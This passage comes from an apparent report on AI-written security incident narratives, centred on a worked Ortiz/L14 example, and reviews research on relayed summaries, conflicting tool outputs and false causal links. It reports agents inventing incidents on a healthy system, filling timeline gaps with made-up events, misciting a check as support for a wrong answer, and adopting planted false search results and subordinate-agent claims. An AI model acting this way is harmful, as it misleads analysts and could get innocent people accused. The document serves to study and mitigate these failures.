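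Repeated summarizing can make a text sound less certain as well as more certain. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged to extremely assertive. The hedged versions became more assertive and the assertive ones less so, until all ten had nearly the same moderate tone. In an incident report, this could be as harmful as exaggeration, because a well-supported finding and a guess would sound alike.

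The researchers also relayed texts that contained four competing arguments about a policy. The weaker arguments lost more of their content than the stronger ones, mainly when both appeared in the same text. If the same happens in incident summaries, a routine explanation might disappear because it was less striking than the attack story.

Each follow-up experiment on readers had about 200 participants. People who read the original library article answered 81 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for those who read the version from the end of the chain. This gap mostly reflects facts missing from the relayed version, which its readers had no chance to recall. They also rated that version as less informative, so they noticed at least some of the loss.

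The credibility ratings come from the sweetener texts, not the library article. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the original hedged text 3.8 and the relayed version 4.4. The assertive text rose from 3.4 to 4.3. Readers also found the confidence of the relayed versions more appropriate. This may be reasonable, because the originals were deliberately extreme and a moderate version of either could well deserve more trust. The experiments therefore do not show that the same readers lost facts and gained confidence, although the two effects together would be dangerous in a SOC.

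### Which omissions matter

A summary has to leave things out. Hugging Face's investigation covered more than 17,000 recorded events, and an account that included them all would be too long to be useful. Adding a caveat to every sentence would be little better, because readers could not tell which caveats were important.

Human writers also omit facts and uncertainty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. All 98 notes differed from their transcripts in at least one important way. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy, and some clinicians recorded a tentative remark, such as "I think you've got a little contusion", as a definite diagnosis. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note can legitimately leave facts out.

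Experts disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions from 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 56 percent clinically meaningful, but both considered only 28 percent meaningful. A written rubric may reduce such disagreement. When Fox and colleagues asked two language models to grade how much individual facts mattered, the models agreed little more than chance would predict. Two other models that used a written rubric agreed much more, though they graded a different set of facts.

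A SOC could treat an omission as important if the missing item would change the verdict or the reader's confidence in it. Suppose a narrative leaves an analyst with odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent, that someone stole data from L14, but omits a backup schedule that is ten times as likely to exist if the transfer was harmless. Knowing about the schedule would lower the odds to 0.4 to 1, or 29 percent, and change the verdict. The writer can leave out L14's serial number because it would not affect the verdict or the analyst's confidence.

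Small omissions can add up. An item with a likelihood ratio of 0.7 would lower the 80 percent only to 74, but five independent items like that would lower it to 40. A reviewer should consider the omitted items together as well as one at a time. Whether an omission matters also depends on what the reader has to decide. An executive may not need to know who owns L14, but a responder who lacks that fact could isolate the wrong laptop.

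The rule also applies to searches that nobody has run. If any plausible result would change the verdict, the narrative should mention the missing search. Applying the rule requires starting from the records and the list of searches, because checking each claim in the narrative can miss what was left out.

An account of the Ortiz incident that followed this rule could still be short:

> A suspicious email reached Ortiz at 08:40. The gateway does not log clicks. At 09:02 someone signed in to her account from a new country, and we have not yet asked whether she is traveling. Laptop L14, which belongs to another employee, sent 2.1 GB to cloud storage at 08:55 and ran an encoded PowerShell command at 09:05. We have not checked its backup schedule. We have found no record that connects L14 with Ortiz's account.

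This version is about three times as long as the original and much less satisfying as a story. The sentences about what nobody has checked show which questions to answer before anyone concludes that there was an attack, but an analyst editing this version for a manager may be tempted to delete them.

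## Contradictions between tools

The five records in the Ortiz case are consistent with one another, although the narrative conflicts with the firewall record. When an investigation uses ten or more tools, some of their records will often conflict. The AI system then has to write one account from conflicting records, and the right way to do that depends on why they differ.

### Kinds of conflict

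| Cause | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different clocks | The firewall logs a transfer at 08:55, and the storage provider logs it at 09:15 | A comparison of both clocks with a time server |
| Different names | The firewall lists a network address, the endpoint tool lists L14 and the inventory lists asset 2093 | The log of which machine held the address at that moment |
| Different definitions | One service calls a domain malicious because it hosts adware, while another reserves the word for domains that control infected machines | The reason behind each verdict |
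| Stale data | The inventory assigns L14 to an employee who returned it last week | The date of the entry |
| Faulty tool | After a bad update, a detector labels every large transfer an attack | The raw traffic, or a test on known cases |

When tools use different names or definitions, both records can be right, and translating between them resolves the conflict. A stale record was right once, and may still be the correct one for an incident from before the laptop changed hands. The only good reason to discard a record altogether is that the tool was faulty.

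A tool may also resolve a query to the wrong entity, a possibility mentioned in *MemToC* (2026), which tests conflicts between tools and a model's own knowledge. An analyst investigating one laptop would then have an accurate record of a different one. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), which tests long reports based on many tools, treats failure to reconcile sources as a separate error.

### How prose hides a conflict

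Suppose the storage provider in the Ortiz case did log the transfer at 09:15. The PowerShell command ran at 09:05, between the two logged times, so its place in the story depends on which clock is right. A narrative can hide this in three ways:

- It can choose one record: "An attacker ran PowerShell and then uploaded 2.1 GB."
- It can blend the two: "At about 09:05, an attacker ran PowerShell and uploaded 2.1 GB."
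- It can stay vague: "That morning, an attacker ran PowerShell and uploaded 2.1 GB."

The first version uses the provider's time without mentioning the firewall's. The second creates a coincidence that appears in neither log. The third gives timing that agrees with every record, so someone checking it against the logs would pass it, but a reader would not learn that the order of events is in doubt.

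### Four detectors and small models

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tested what language models do when security tools contradict one another. It used a public dataset of laboratory network traffic from 2017. Each item was a summary of one connection, called a flow, that was either harmless or one of five kinds of attack, such as a port scan or password guessing.

Four detectors labeled every flow. Two were almost perfect, and a third, based on simple rules, was right 99.3 percent of the time. The fourth could only tell normal traffic from abnormal, and was right 81 percent of the time. Zhang then replaced the output of one, two or three detectors with the same wrong answer, making an attack look harmless or harmless traffic look like an attack. Each wrong answer came with a confidence score typical of that detector's correct answers, so the score did not reveal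 the error.

The main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small enough to run on a laptop. Each received a table of the four outputs and had to name the kind of traffic or abstain, which would pass the flow to a human analyst. Abstentions counted as errors. The ranges below cover two versions of the test, one in which the same detectors stayed wrong and one in which the faulty detectors changed from flow to flow.

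| Wrong detectors | Qwen: correct | Qwen: adopted the wrong answer | Llama: correct | Llama: adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 97% | – |
| One | 64–72% | 2% | 50–54% | 0% |
| Two | 29–34% | 17–19% | 16–21% | 7–10% |
| Three | 7–8% | 49–52% | 0% | 39–40% |

When one of the four detectors was wrong, the models almost never adopted its answer. When they failed to give the right answer, they mostly abstained, even though the other three detectors were working normally. Zhang then varied only the wrong detector's confidence. As it rose from 0.5 to 0.99, Qwen's abstention rate rose from 1 to 13 percent, but no model adopted the wrong answer more often.

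The models' written reasons suggest that they were counting tools. When they abstained, 94 percent of their explanations cited a conflict between tools, even when three of the four agreed. When they adopted a wrong answer, 95 percent cited the number of tools that supported it. Asking the models to reason step by step helped Llama when one detector was wrong, but when three were wrong, it made both models more likely to adopt the wrong answer.

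Llama also abstained when the detectors disagreed but nothing was broken. On 300 such flows, it abstained 63 percent of the time and was right only 37 percent of the time, while simple statistical methods were right on at least 99 percent. Abstaining is safer than writing a confident false account, but Zhang estimates that it would send analysts about 2,400 easily resolved flows a day at this dataset's traffic levels.

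### Larger models and free prose

The largest model in Zhang's experiment had 14 billion parameters, and it abstained more often than the 7-billion version. Much larger models may behave differently. The format also encouraged caution, because it showed the conflicting outputs side by side and let the model choose "abstain" as its verdict. A model writing an incident narrative has no verdict field to fill in and can leave the conflict out.

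*AgentAbstain* tests 17 leading models from 2024 to 2026 on tasks that include conflicts between tools. In one task, a user asks an agent to confirm that a file is the approved 2024 version and to write a briefing from it. The file's metadata gives 2024, but the registry gives 2025, so the agent should stop or ask. Each task has a matching version without the conflict, in which the agent should go ahead.

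On average, the agents handled both twins correctly in 28 percent of the pairs involving conflicting evidence, the lowest figure for any of the benchmark's eight categories. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, did so in 40 percent. In most failures, the agents went ahead despite the conflict, whereas Zhang's small models had stopped too readily. In 74 percent of failures across the three categories where trouble appears only during the work, the agents had already received a tool result that revealed it.

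Free-form answers show little sign of caution either. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered web search results to include a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Fourteen models adopted the wrong answer 68 percent of the time on average. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, did so about half the time. These four adopted it in 33 to 40 percent of cases even when they had answered the question correctly without searching.

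In the search and calculation tests, only 4.2 percent of the answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user. Yet when two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, 88 to 96 percent of their reasoning traces mentioned a conflict. An incident report can therefore omit a conflict that appeared in the model's reasoning during the investigation.

Yang and colleagues studied conflicts between a tool and the model's own knowledge, so the model saw no other tool contradict the wrong one, whereas Zhang's wrong detector appeared next to three correct ones. The two results are compatible because models may hesitate when they see tools disagree but still believe a tool when they see nothing that contradicts it. A coordinator that receives only one specialist agent's summary of an event also sees no conflicting report. When Yang and colleagues planted a false claim in a subordinate agent's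 report on a long document, the claim determined the main agent's answer 95 percent of the time.

The abstentions Zhang reported therefore probably do not carry over to incident narratives. To test this directly, researchers could give a current model conflicting security records and ask it for a free-form report.

### Contradictory documents

Tests with ordinary documents resemble the writing task more closely. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) inserted two contradictory sentences into collections of news articles. For example, one sentence might name John Delcroft as the original singer of an invented band, and the other might name John Ashwren. They then asked 12 models who the singer was.

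Nearly every answer gave only one of the two names. GPT-5.2 gave both in none of 2,400 answers with about 1,000 words of news, and in 13 answers with 25,000 words. No model gave both in more than 1 percent of answers.

Östling and Kurfalı instructed the models to answer with only a full name, which partly explains why the models reported so few conflicts. When they removed that instruction in a smaller test, the models reported more conflicts but still missed a large majority. They also ran reasoning models at the lowest effort. They cite earlier work in which top models told to look for contradictions found about 60 percent of the planted ones. A SOC would therefore do better to make the search for conflicts a separate step than to rely on the narrative to include them.

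Longer answers have room for both versions, but models do not always include both. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models passages that disagreed on a contentious question and asked for three-paragraph reports. About half of the claims in the reports were supported by some passages and contradicted by others. Instructions to hedge and to note conflicts changed this share by no more than about two percentage points. The measure may be too harsh, because a balanced sentence such as "A reports X, but B reports Y" can be split into two claims that each count as conflicted.

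When records conflict, a model does not always follow the better one. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) had small models predict whether a risk would be high or low from two sources that supported opposite answers. The models followed the more recent source fairly reliably, but explicit signs that a source was unreliable had less effect. The models also tended to give more weight to whichever source came later in the prompt.

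The worst results came from a forecasting tool that had supposedly analyzed the same measurements the model could see. When the measurements came first, some models followed the tool's wrong forecast almost every time. A risk score calculated from logs might likewise outweigh the logs. However, the tested models had to choose one answer, whereas Zhang's could abstain.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that models generally prefer more credible sources, but that repeating a claim can reverse this preference, and that prompting does not fully correct the problem. The same could happen when a SIEM repeats an endpoint tool's alert. Small conflicts may be the easiest to miss, since models in *Who's Who* (2024) generally did better on questions with more conflicting answers than on those with fewer.

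Reasoning helps models choose between conflicting sources, at least when one is plainly better. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) paired reliable sources with poor ones, such as an encyclopedia article with fan fiction, and found that reasoning models chose the right fact more often. Larger models within the same family were not consistently better. The models tested are now more than a year old.

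### Combining records openly

Statisticians have long had methods for combining unreliable sources. These methods follow stated rules, unlike a sentence in a narrative, so an analyst can see why they produced one answer over another and when to distrust the result.

A **majority vote** accepts the answer that the most tools support. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97 percent of the time. The method fails when tools share a fault, because each copy of the mistake counts as another vote.

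When tools disagree, analysts can weight each tool's vote by its measured reliability. Suppose one tool has been right on 95 percent of past cases and two others on 70 percent each. The first reports an attack, and the other two report harmless traffic. If the errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds favor an attack by 19 to 5.4, or about 3.5 to 1, even though a majority vote would favor harmless traffic. The weights become unreliable if a tool breaks after its reliability was measured. The tool's own confidence figure can't replace that measurement, because a faulty tool can report high confidence.

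Often nobody knows how reliable each tool is. **Dawid–Skene estimation**, a method from 1979, infers each tool's error rate from patterns of agreement between the tools. It guesses the right answers from the tools' votes, estimates how often each tool departs from those answers, adjusts each tool's weight, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much.

A simple case shows why agreement contains this information. Suppose three tools give yes-or-no answers, with independent errors that are equally common for both answers. Two tools with accuracies a and b will agree with probability

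P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If tools A and B agree on 82 percent of cases, and C agrees with each of them on 66 percent, the figures fit accuracies of 90, 90 and 70 percent exactly, but they also fit 10, 10 and 30 percent. The method has to assume that the tools are mostly right, so if most of them share a fault, it will rate the faulty tools as the accurate ones.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) applies a related idea to text. Its system breaks sources into claims and scores each source by how much more it agrees with the others on the same claim than would be expected between unrelated claims, so endorsing everything does not raise a source's score. In the paper's example, three pages warn of severe weather in Paris and two promote an outdoor park, so the system can drop the park pages before it writes a summary. The method assumes that sources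 err independently, and it could fail if the park's page were copied many times.

**An independent check on raw data.** Zhang's own method adds evidence that the detectors cannot alter. It first takes an equal vote among them. If they conflict enough, or if the check disagrees with the vote, it compares the flow itself with known examples of each kind of traffic:

trust score = distance to the nearest example of any other kind ÷ distance to the nearest example of the proposed kind

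If a flow is at distance 2 from the nearest known port scan and 6 from the nearest example of anything else, the score for "port scan" is 3. Any score above 1 supports the proposed answer. A fixed rule then picks the higher-scoring of the two leading candidates, and abstains if neither scores above 1.

| Wrong detectors | Majority vote | Weighted by measured reliability | Dawid–Skene | Zhang's rule |
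|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 71–72% | 98% | 87–100% | 100% |
| Two | 28–31% | 53–55% | 45–84% | 100% |
| Three | 0% | 7% | 0% | 80–83% |

The advantage is large, but the check was unusually good because it classified every flow in the test correctly on its own. Zhang therefore also tested it with 5 to 30 percent of the known examples mislabeled. The check's accuracy fell to between 90 and 59 percent, and the full method's accuracy fell with it, even when all four detectors were right. Counting the check as a fifth vote worked better when at most one detector was faulty, keeping accuracy at 98 percent or higher. Zhang's method remained better with two or more faulty detectors.

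A SOC therefore has to measure how accurate its check is before deciding how much authority to give it. The check must also rely on different evidence from the detectors. Zhang's check uses the same traffic as most of the detectors, so an attacker who disguises that traffic could fool them all.

A language model can also misreport a check that gave the right answer. In an earlier version of the method, a model made the final decision and adopted the false answer on 307 flows. The check supported the right answer on all of them, but 88 percent of the model's explanations cited it as support for the wrong one. An analyst who read only those explanations would have thought independent evidence confirmed the mistake. A revised prompt that stated the check's result in words, such as "supports DoS", nearly eliminated these errors. Zhang designed that prompt after seeing the failures, however, and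 treats the improvement as a hypothesis.

### Showing a conflict or resolving it first

Researchers score answers to contradictory sources in opposite ways. Ahdritz and Kleiman mark an answer wrong if it gives both versions, which suits their test because a reader gains nothing from fan fiction's version of an agency's budget. Östling and Kurfalı count only an answer with both versions as a success. That rule suits their test because two equally credible news articles leave the question open.

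Resolving conflicts first makes the most sense when they are frequent and easy to resolve. Code can convert time zones and match the different names tools give the same laptop more reliably than a tired analyst can. On the flows where Zhang's detectors genuinely disagreed, a fixed rule was right at least 99 percent of the time, so reviewing each one would leave an analyst less time for real attacks.

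Every method of resolving conflicts between tools fails under some conditions, and the finished narrative doesn't show when this has happened. The analyst may know the fact that would resolve the conflict, for example that a laptop changed hands last week. The conflict can also be a lead, because a clock that is 20 minutes wrong may be a sign of tampering or make the timelines of other incidents inaccurate.

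Pointing out conflicts helps language models correct their answers. When Liu and colleagues told four models which of their answers rested on conflicting documents and asked them to try again, the models corrected 37 to 74 percent of their wrong answers in that group and changed fewer than 4 percent of the right ones to wrong ones. This result doesn't show whether analysts would benefit as much.

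A SOC does not have to choose one policy for every conflict. It can let a tested rule settle the routine ones, keep both records and the rule's decision in a log, and show the analyst any conflict whose outcome would change what to do next. The two transfer times in the Ortiz case belong in the narrative, because they determine whether the PowerShell command could have started the transfer:

> The firewall logged the transfer at 08:55, and the storage provider logged it at 09:15. The PowerShell command ran at 09:05. We have not compared the clocks, so we do not know whether the transfer or the command came first.

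## Unsupported links of sequence, cause and identity

A narrative can describe the sign-in to Ortiz's account and the transfer from laptop L14 correctly and still connect them wrongly. The sentence "After signing in, the attacker uploaded 2.1 GB" links the two events in three ways. "After" puts them in order, "the attacker" attributes both to one person, and the whole sentence suggests that the sign-in made the upload possible. These links are so brief that a reader can easily mistake them for part of the record.

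### What each link needs

| Link | Claim | Evidence needed | In the five records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | The sign-in came before the transfer | Both times, the possible error of each clock, and whether each log gives the start or the end of an event | The reverse order: transfer at 08:55, sign-in at 09:02 |
| Cause | The sign-in led to the transfer | The right order, a recorded path between the two, and a reason to think the transfer would not have happened anyway | No path |
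| Identity | The same person did both | An identifier that both records share and other people are unlikely to share | No shared identifier |

The two times are seven minutes apart, so their order is certain only if the combined error of the two clocks is less than seven minutes. Errors of up to two minutes per clock would not change the order, but errors of up to five minutes could. The analyst also needs to know whether the firewall recorded the start or the end of the transfer. At 20 megabits per second, 2.1 GB takes 14 minutes to send, so a transfer that started at 08:55 would still have been running at the sign-in, while one that ended at 08:55 would have been over. If the clocks are right, the transfer began before the sign-in in both cases.

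Even if the sign-in had come first, it might not have caused the transfer. An analyst would look for a path between them, such as a remote session on L14 that began with the sign-in and then started the upload program. The analyst would also check L14's usual traffic. If L14 sends about 2 GB every morning, the transfer would probably have happened without the sign-in.

A session token issued at the sign-in and used again for the upload would be strong evidence that the same actor did both, while a network address shared by a whole office would be weak evidence. Causally linked events can involve different people, as when a thief sells a password to someone who then uses it, and one intruder may do two unrelated things. Mistakes of identity can also involve machines, as in a South Florida case in which an AI system wrongly reported malware on a host.

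Good evidence that both events happened puts only an upper limit on the probability that they are linked. If the sign-in and the transfer are each 99 percent likely to have happened, the probability that both happened is at least 98 percent, but the probability that one person did both could be anything from 0 to 99 percent.

### Instructions that ask for causal prose

Some systems explicitly prompt their models for these links. *An Automated Attack Investigation Approach Leveraging Threat-Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (Dai, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ANANKE. It turns a computer's logs into a graph that connects programs, files and network addresses through recorded actions, such as a program writing a file. Starting from an alert, a language model examines everything directly connected to each suspicious item, adds any new suspicious items to a queue and continues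 until the queue is empty. The model then writes the report in a final call.

The search prompt includes the instruction "Infer causality between the current and previous window based on behavioral continuity". A window is a short run of log events. The report prompt enforces chronological order and, in the paper's words, "explicitly links causality across reasoning steps". It also includes instructions to turn "fragmented results" into a coherent report organized by the Kill Chain, a framework that divides an attack into successive stages.

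Behavioral continuity is a good reason to suspect a connection, but ordinary work can look continuous too. An employee who opens an attachment, runs a program and uploads a file produces much the same sequence of events as an intruder. A model told to link every step also has little opportunity to report that two steps may be unrelated. The paper prints shortened versions of its prompts, which contain no rule for uncertain links, though the full versions may.

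ANANKE does have safeguards. Many connections in its graph are direct evidence of cause, such as a log entry showing that one program started another. The prompt includes a warning against mistaking normal system processes for malicious ones. The model also receives the most similar passage from a library of known attacks, and the final report must include "clear forensic evidence for each phase".

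Evidence for each phase supports the events in that phase, but the link between two phases could still have no evidence. The library may add to the problem because each entry includes a prediction of the attack's next stage. That prediction could help the model find a real record of the stage or lead it to assume that one exists.

In tests on 15 attack scenarios, ANANKE flagged 97.1 percent of the malicious events and only 0.2 percent of the harmless ones. But those scores count events, so a report that linked the right events incorrectly would score just as well. Every scenario also contained a real attack, and Dai and colleagues leave false alerts outside the scope of their work. They argue that a report based on a false alert would not form a complete attack chain, so analysts could recognize and discard it. That holds only if the model does not build such a chain when there is no attack.

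### How diagnoses of outages go wrong

Research on outages offers better evidence about false links. Root cause analysis is the search for the fault behind an outage. Researchers usually study it by breaking a test system on purpose, so they know the true cause, which security investigators seldom do. Outages are also easier to investigate than attacks in at least one respect, because attackers can plant false clues.

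*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, January 2026) reported on six open-weight models that diagnosed faults in two cloud applications. The models received a set of alerts and either a map of the system or tools for exploring such a map. They had to name the three most likely causes and trace how each fault had spread. The most accurate model included the right component and type of fault among its three answers in at most 36 percent of cases on the easier application and 9 percent on the harder one.

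The researchers identified 16 kinds of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in about 3,000 runs:

- General failures were fabricated evidence, wrong order in time, unsupported causes, insufficient evidence, early fixation on one explanation, invalid inference and self-contradiction.
- Failures specific to diagnosis were misread measurements, blaming the component that reported a problem, blaming one copy of a service without evidence against that copy, and arbitrary choice of evidence.
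- Procedural failures were not updating a belief, treating imagined tool output as real, excessive speculation, repetition without progress and arithmetic errors.

Several of the examples written for the GPT-5 judge show false links. In one, a model blames a database save that began at 12:20 for memory problems that began at 12:15. In another, a model blames disk activity on one machine for delays in a service that runs elsewhere. In a third, a web service logs an error in another service it depends on, and the model blames the web service.

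The average run contained about five of the 16 kinds of failure. The most common group was fabricated evidence, insufficient evidence, wrong order and unsupported causes. But early fixation, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and not updating a belief most clearly predicted a wrong answer. When any of these was present, the rate of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower.

Runs in which a model gave insufficient evidence or blamed the reporting component were more often correct. Riddell and colleagues explain that this is probably because the models had to give three explanations even when they had only one good one, and a run counted as correct if any of the three was right. A badly supported second guess could appear in the same run as a correct first one, so the finding doesn't show that false links are harmless. The results are also only associations, since a hard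 case could cause both repetition and a wrong answer. The models were older ones with 3 to 104 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

The predictors, fixation and arbitrary choice of evidence, are still hard for a reviewer to detect in a finished narrative because they occur during the search and may leave no sign in the text.

### Right answers without the evidence

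A model can also name the right cause without establishing it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the 754 test cases in *Cloud-OpsBench* by injecting faults into a real cluster of servers and saving the output of 12 diagnostic tools. An agent can query the saved system as if it were live. For each case, the researchers listed the facts needed to confirm the cause and allowed for different ways of finding them.

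GPT-5 named the right component and fault in 68 percent of cases on each of two applications. In nearly half of these correct diagnoses, it had not collected all the required evidence (33.1 percent of all cases on one application and 29.4 percent on the other).

In one case, an agent correctly blamed a deliberate delay in a product catalog's code. It had seen the service's response time rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, but it never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. In another, an agent concluded that a database port was wrong after confirming that the connection failed, but it never looked up the port the database actually used.

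Wang and colleagues read 100 correct but incomplete runs by three models to check whether the evidence requirements were too strict. Only 5 established the cause in a valid way that the researchers had not listed. In 73, the agent had stopped at a log message about the symptom without tracing its source. In the other 22, the agent had guessed among several explanations that still fitted the evidence.

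Stopping at a telling symptom can be reasonable when one fault usually produces it, and these agents did reach the right diagnosis. They also chose from a list of possible faults, which made it easier to guess correctly. A SOC has less reason to take this shortcut because many signs of an attack also have harmless causes. The agents had to give only a diagnosis, not a written account, so the benchmark does not show whether they would have admitted what they had not checked.

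Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system collects evidence. When Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in five different agent programs, two were 84 percent accurate on one application, but one had complete evidence in 68 percent of cases and the other in 81 percent. On the second application, changing the program raised the share of cases with complete evidence from 38 to 81 percent, but used about 1.6 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A SOC could therefore get better-supported diagnoses by changing the agent program, without waiting for a better model.

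### Incidents that never happened

The failures so far occurred when something was broken. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Causely*, also questioned agents about a healthy system, a demonstration shop with 24 services. Two of the four setups, OpenAI's Codex and the operations agent HolmesGPT running on Claude Sonnet, described an incident in 67 percent of their runs. Claude Code and HolmesGPT running on a Gemini model never did.

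The percentages are imprecise because each setup answered only three questions about the healthy system, so 67 percent means two runs out of three. The researchers also work for Causely, which sells a product that gives agents a ready-made causal model, and they tested that product against a competing approach. With the product, the false incidents fell to none for HolmesGPT and to one in three for Codex. An independent team should repeat the comparison before a buyer relies on it.

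The individual runs are more informative than the rates. When asked for the root cause of an incident that did not exist, Codex found refused connections in an old log and attributed them to a restart 74 minutes earlier. In a HolmesGPT run, a connection test failed because the agent's own environment lacked the command it needed. The agent concluded that the checkout service was down and described effects on several other services. In another run, HolmesGPT blamed a checkout problem on security certificate errors that were real but unrelated.

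Each story began with a real log entry or tool result and added a false link. The examples suggest that an agent can build a chain from a false alert, so checking for a chain may not expose the error, although ANANKE itself might do better. Asking about an incident as if it had happened makes such a story more likely, and an alert usually implies that one has happened. Agents also took longer when nothing was wrong. Claude Code averaged 348 seconds per question on the healthy system, compared with 92 when there was a fault. An agent can stop once it finds a fault, but it has no equally clear signal that there is none.

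### Declaring the cause undetermined

An agent can avoid naming a false cause by reporting that it found no cause. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared ways of diagnosing 90 outages from eight public datasets. One was mABC, a published system in which several AI agents take different roles, follow the chain of calls between services and vote. mABC declared the cause undetermined in 42 of 89 cases when it used GPT-6 Luna, but gave an answer in 85 of 90 when it used Claude Haiku 5.5.

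Haiku scored 20.0 percent correct and Luna 11.1 percent, but the scoring counted missing answers as wrong. Readers can separate missing answers from wrong ones using the published figures.

| | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 47 | 85 |
| Correct | 10 | 18 |
| Wrong | 37 | 67 |
| Correct, as a share of answers given | 21% | 21% |

Haiku answered more readily, which produced 8 more correct causes and 30 more wrong ones. This is a net benefit only if the value of a correct cause is more than 3.75 times the harm of a wrong one. That may be true during an outage, because an engineer can often test a suggestion in a minute. It is probably not true if a wrong answer leads a SOC to accuse an employee or isolate the wrong laptop.

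More generally, if a correct answer gains G, a wrong one loses L and abstaining does neither, a system should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds L ÷ (L + G). That threshold is 50 percent when the loss equals the gain and 90 percent when the loss is nine times the gain. But abstaining also has drawbacks, since someone else has to do the work and an attacker may have more time. The small models in Zhang's experiment abstained even when three of four detectors agreed, which would overload analysts with easy cases.

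It is also unclear whether Luna abstained in the right cases. The answers it gave were no more accurate than Haiku's, although different cases may be hard for different models. Many of the abstentions were sensible, though, because they came from datasets with few or no records of calls between services, and mABC works by following those calls.

But when Bi and colleagues ran Luna in Codex, where it could choose its own searches, it found the right cause in 69 percent of the 90 cases. In one dataset of five cases, Luna declared every cause undetermined under mABC, while Codex averaged 97 percent across the two models tested there. The "undetermined" verdicts therefore resulted from mABC's search rather than a lack of available evidence. When a narrative calls a cause undetermined, it should list what the system examined, as it should for an empty search result.

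### Naming the attacker

Attribution to a named attacker is the hardest identity link to establish. An analyst has to link an account to a device, the device to a person, and sometimes the person to a criminal group or a government. Each step needs its own evidence, and a capable attacker may have planted some of it. The analyst may never learn the right answer, whereas a researcher who injected a fault already knows the cause.

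Suppose 50 known groups are equally likely to be behind an intrusion, so each has a probability of 2 percent. The intruder used a tool that one group uses in 80 percent of its attacks and the others use in 10 percent. The likelihood ratio is 8, which raises that group's probability only to 14 percent. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise it to 57 percent. But if a public report describes both clues, an imitator could copy them together, and the second would add much less. The calculation also assumes that the true attacker is one of the 50 groups.

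When a narrative names the group because the tool is "associated with" that group, it leaves out the other 49. The training data of a language model trained on published reports will include many sentences that pair a tool with a group, and few about everyone else who used the tool.

In *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026) asked ChatGPT to determine an attacker's identity from an email's header, which contains the sender's address and technical details of the delivery. ChatGPT inferred identities from forged headers, sometimes with too much confidence. A human investigator checked whether the apparent sender's domain had authorized the message, recognized the forgery and reported that headers alone could not confirm who the attacker was. In a related test, ChatGPT filled gaps in a phone's activity timeline with invented events, while the human marked the gaps.

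This is weak evidence about how often such errors happen. The study used about 20 cases, and researchers from the same laboratory supplied the human analysis and judged ChatGPT's. The prompt also asked for an identity that the header could not establish. The study does show that ChatGPT can give a name in response to such a request, and managers make similar requests after serious breaches.

A SOC can often put off identifying the attacker, because it can reset Ortiz's password, preserve the logs and isolate L14 without knowing who it was. The attacker's name matters more for a criminal complaint, a public accusation or a sanctions check before a ransom payment. These leave more time to gather evidence, and a wrong name does more damage.

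### Conjecture as a way to search

Investigators cannot rely only on established links, because they need a conjecture to decide where to look next. When Dai and colleagues had ANANKE follow every connection from an alert without guidance, an investigation took 21 hours and flagged 71 percent of harmless events. With local searches guided by knowledge of past attacks, it took one hour and flagged 0.2 percent of them.

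In one outage that Bi and colleagues describe, a shopping cart service was failing, and mABC wrongly identified the cart as the cause. An agent that wrote its own database queries found 1,291 log lines in which the inventory service refused the cart's connections. The inventory service had reported no errors, but the agent suspected it and checked how many requests it was receiving. The number had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to none. This confirmed that the inventory service was the cause, and the agent ran the check only because it had first guessed so.

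The 73 Cloud-OpsBench runs that ended at a symptom also needed another guess and another query. Instructing an agent to infer causes therefore makes sense while it is searching, but becomes risky when the report includes those inferences without the tests.

The writer can keep the benefit by labeling a conjecture as one and naming a record that could refute it. For the Ortiz case, the label might look like this:

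> The person who signed in to Ortiz's account at 09:02 may also have sent the data from L14, but this link is not established. The firewall logged the transfer at 08:55, so that person would have needed earlier access to the laptop. A scheduled backup would also explain the transfer. The next checks are for sessions on L14 before 08:55 and for the owner of the storage account that received the data.

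Labeling a link takes little effort, but the next summary may drop the label. Hedges were among the first details lost in Ghafouri and Ferrara's relays, so it is safer to record a link's status in a separate field than to rely on the word "may".

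## What analysts do with AI-written accounts

Labels on conjectures and lists of missing searches help only if analysts pay attention to them. The experiments on mock jurors suggest that a good story could draw attention away from such details. Two recent studies, one at Google and one at a large university, followed security analysts as they worked with AI-written accounts. In both, analysts caught errors and reused much of the text. Neither study measured how confident the accounts made analysts.

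### Persuasion, reliance and reuse

Persuasion is a change in what a reader believes. Reliance is acting on a text or adopting its conclusion, whether or not one believes it. Reuse is copying its words. An analyst who doubts the Ortiz narrative may still reset Ortiz's password because a reset takes little effort. Another analyst may paste the narrative's timeline into a report that closes the case as harmless. Someone who believes every word may write a new report that shares little of the narrative's wording.

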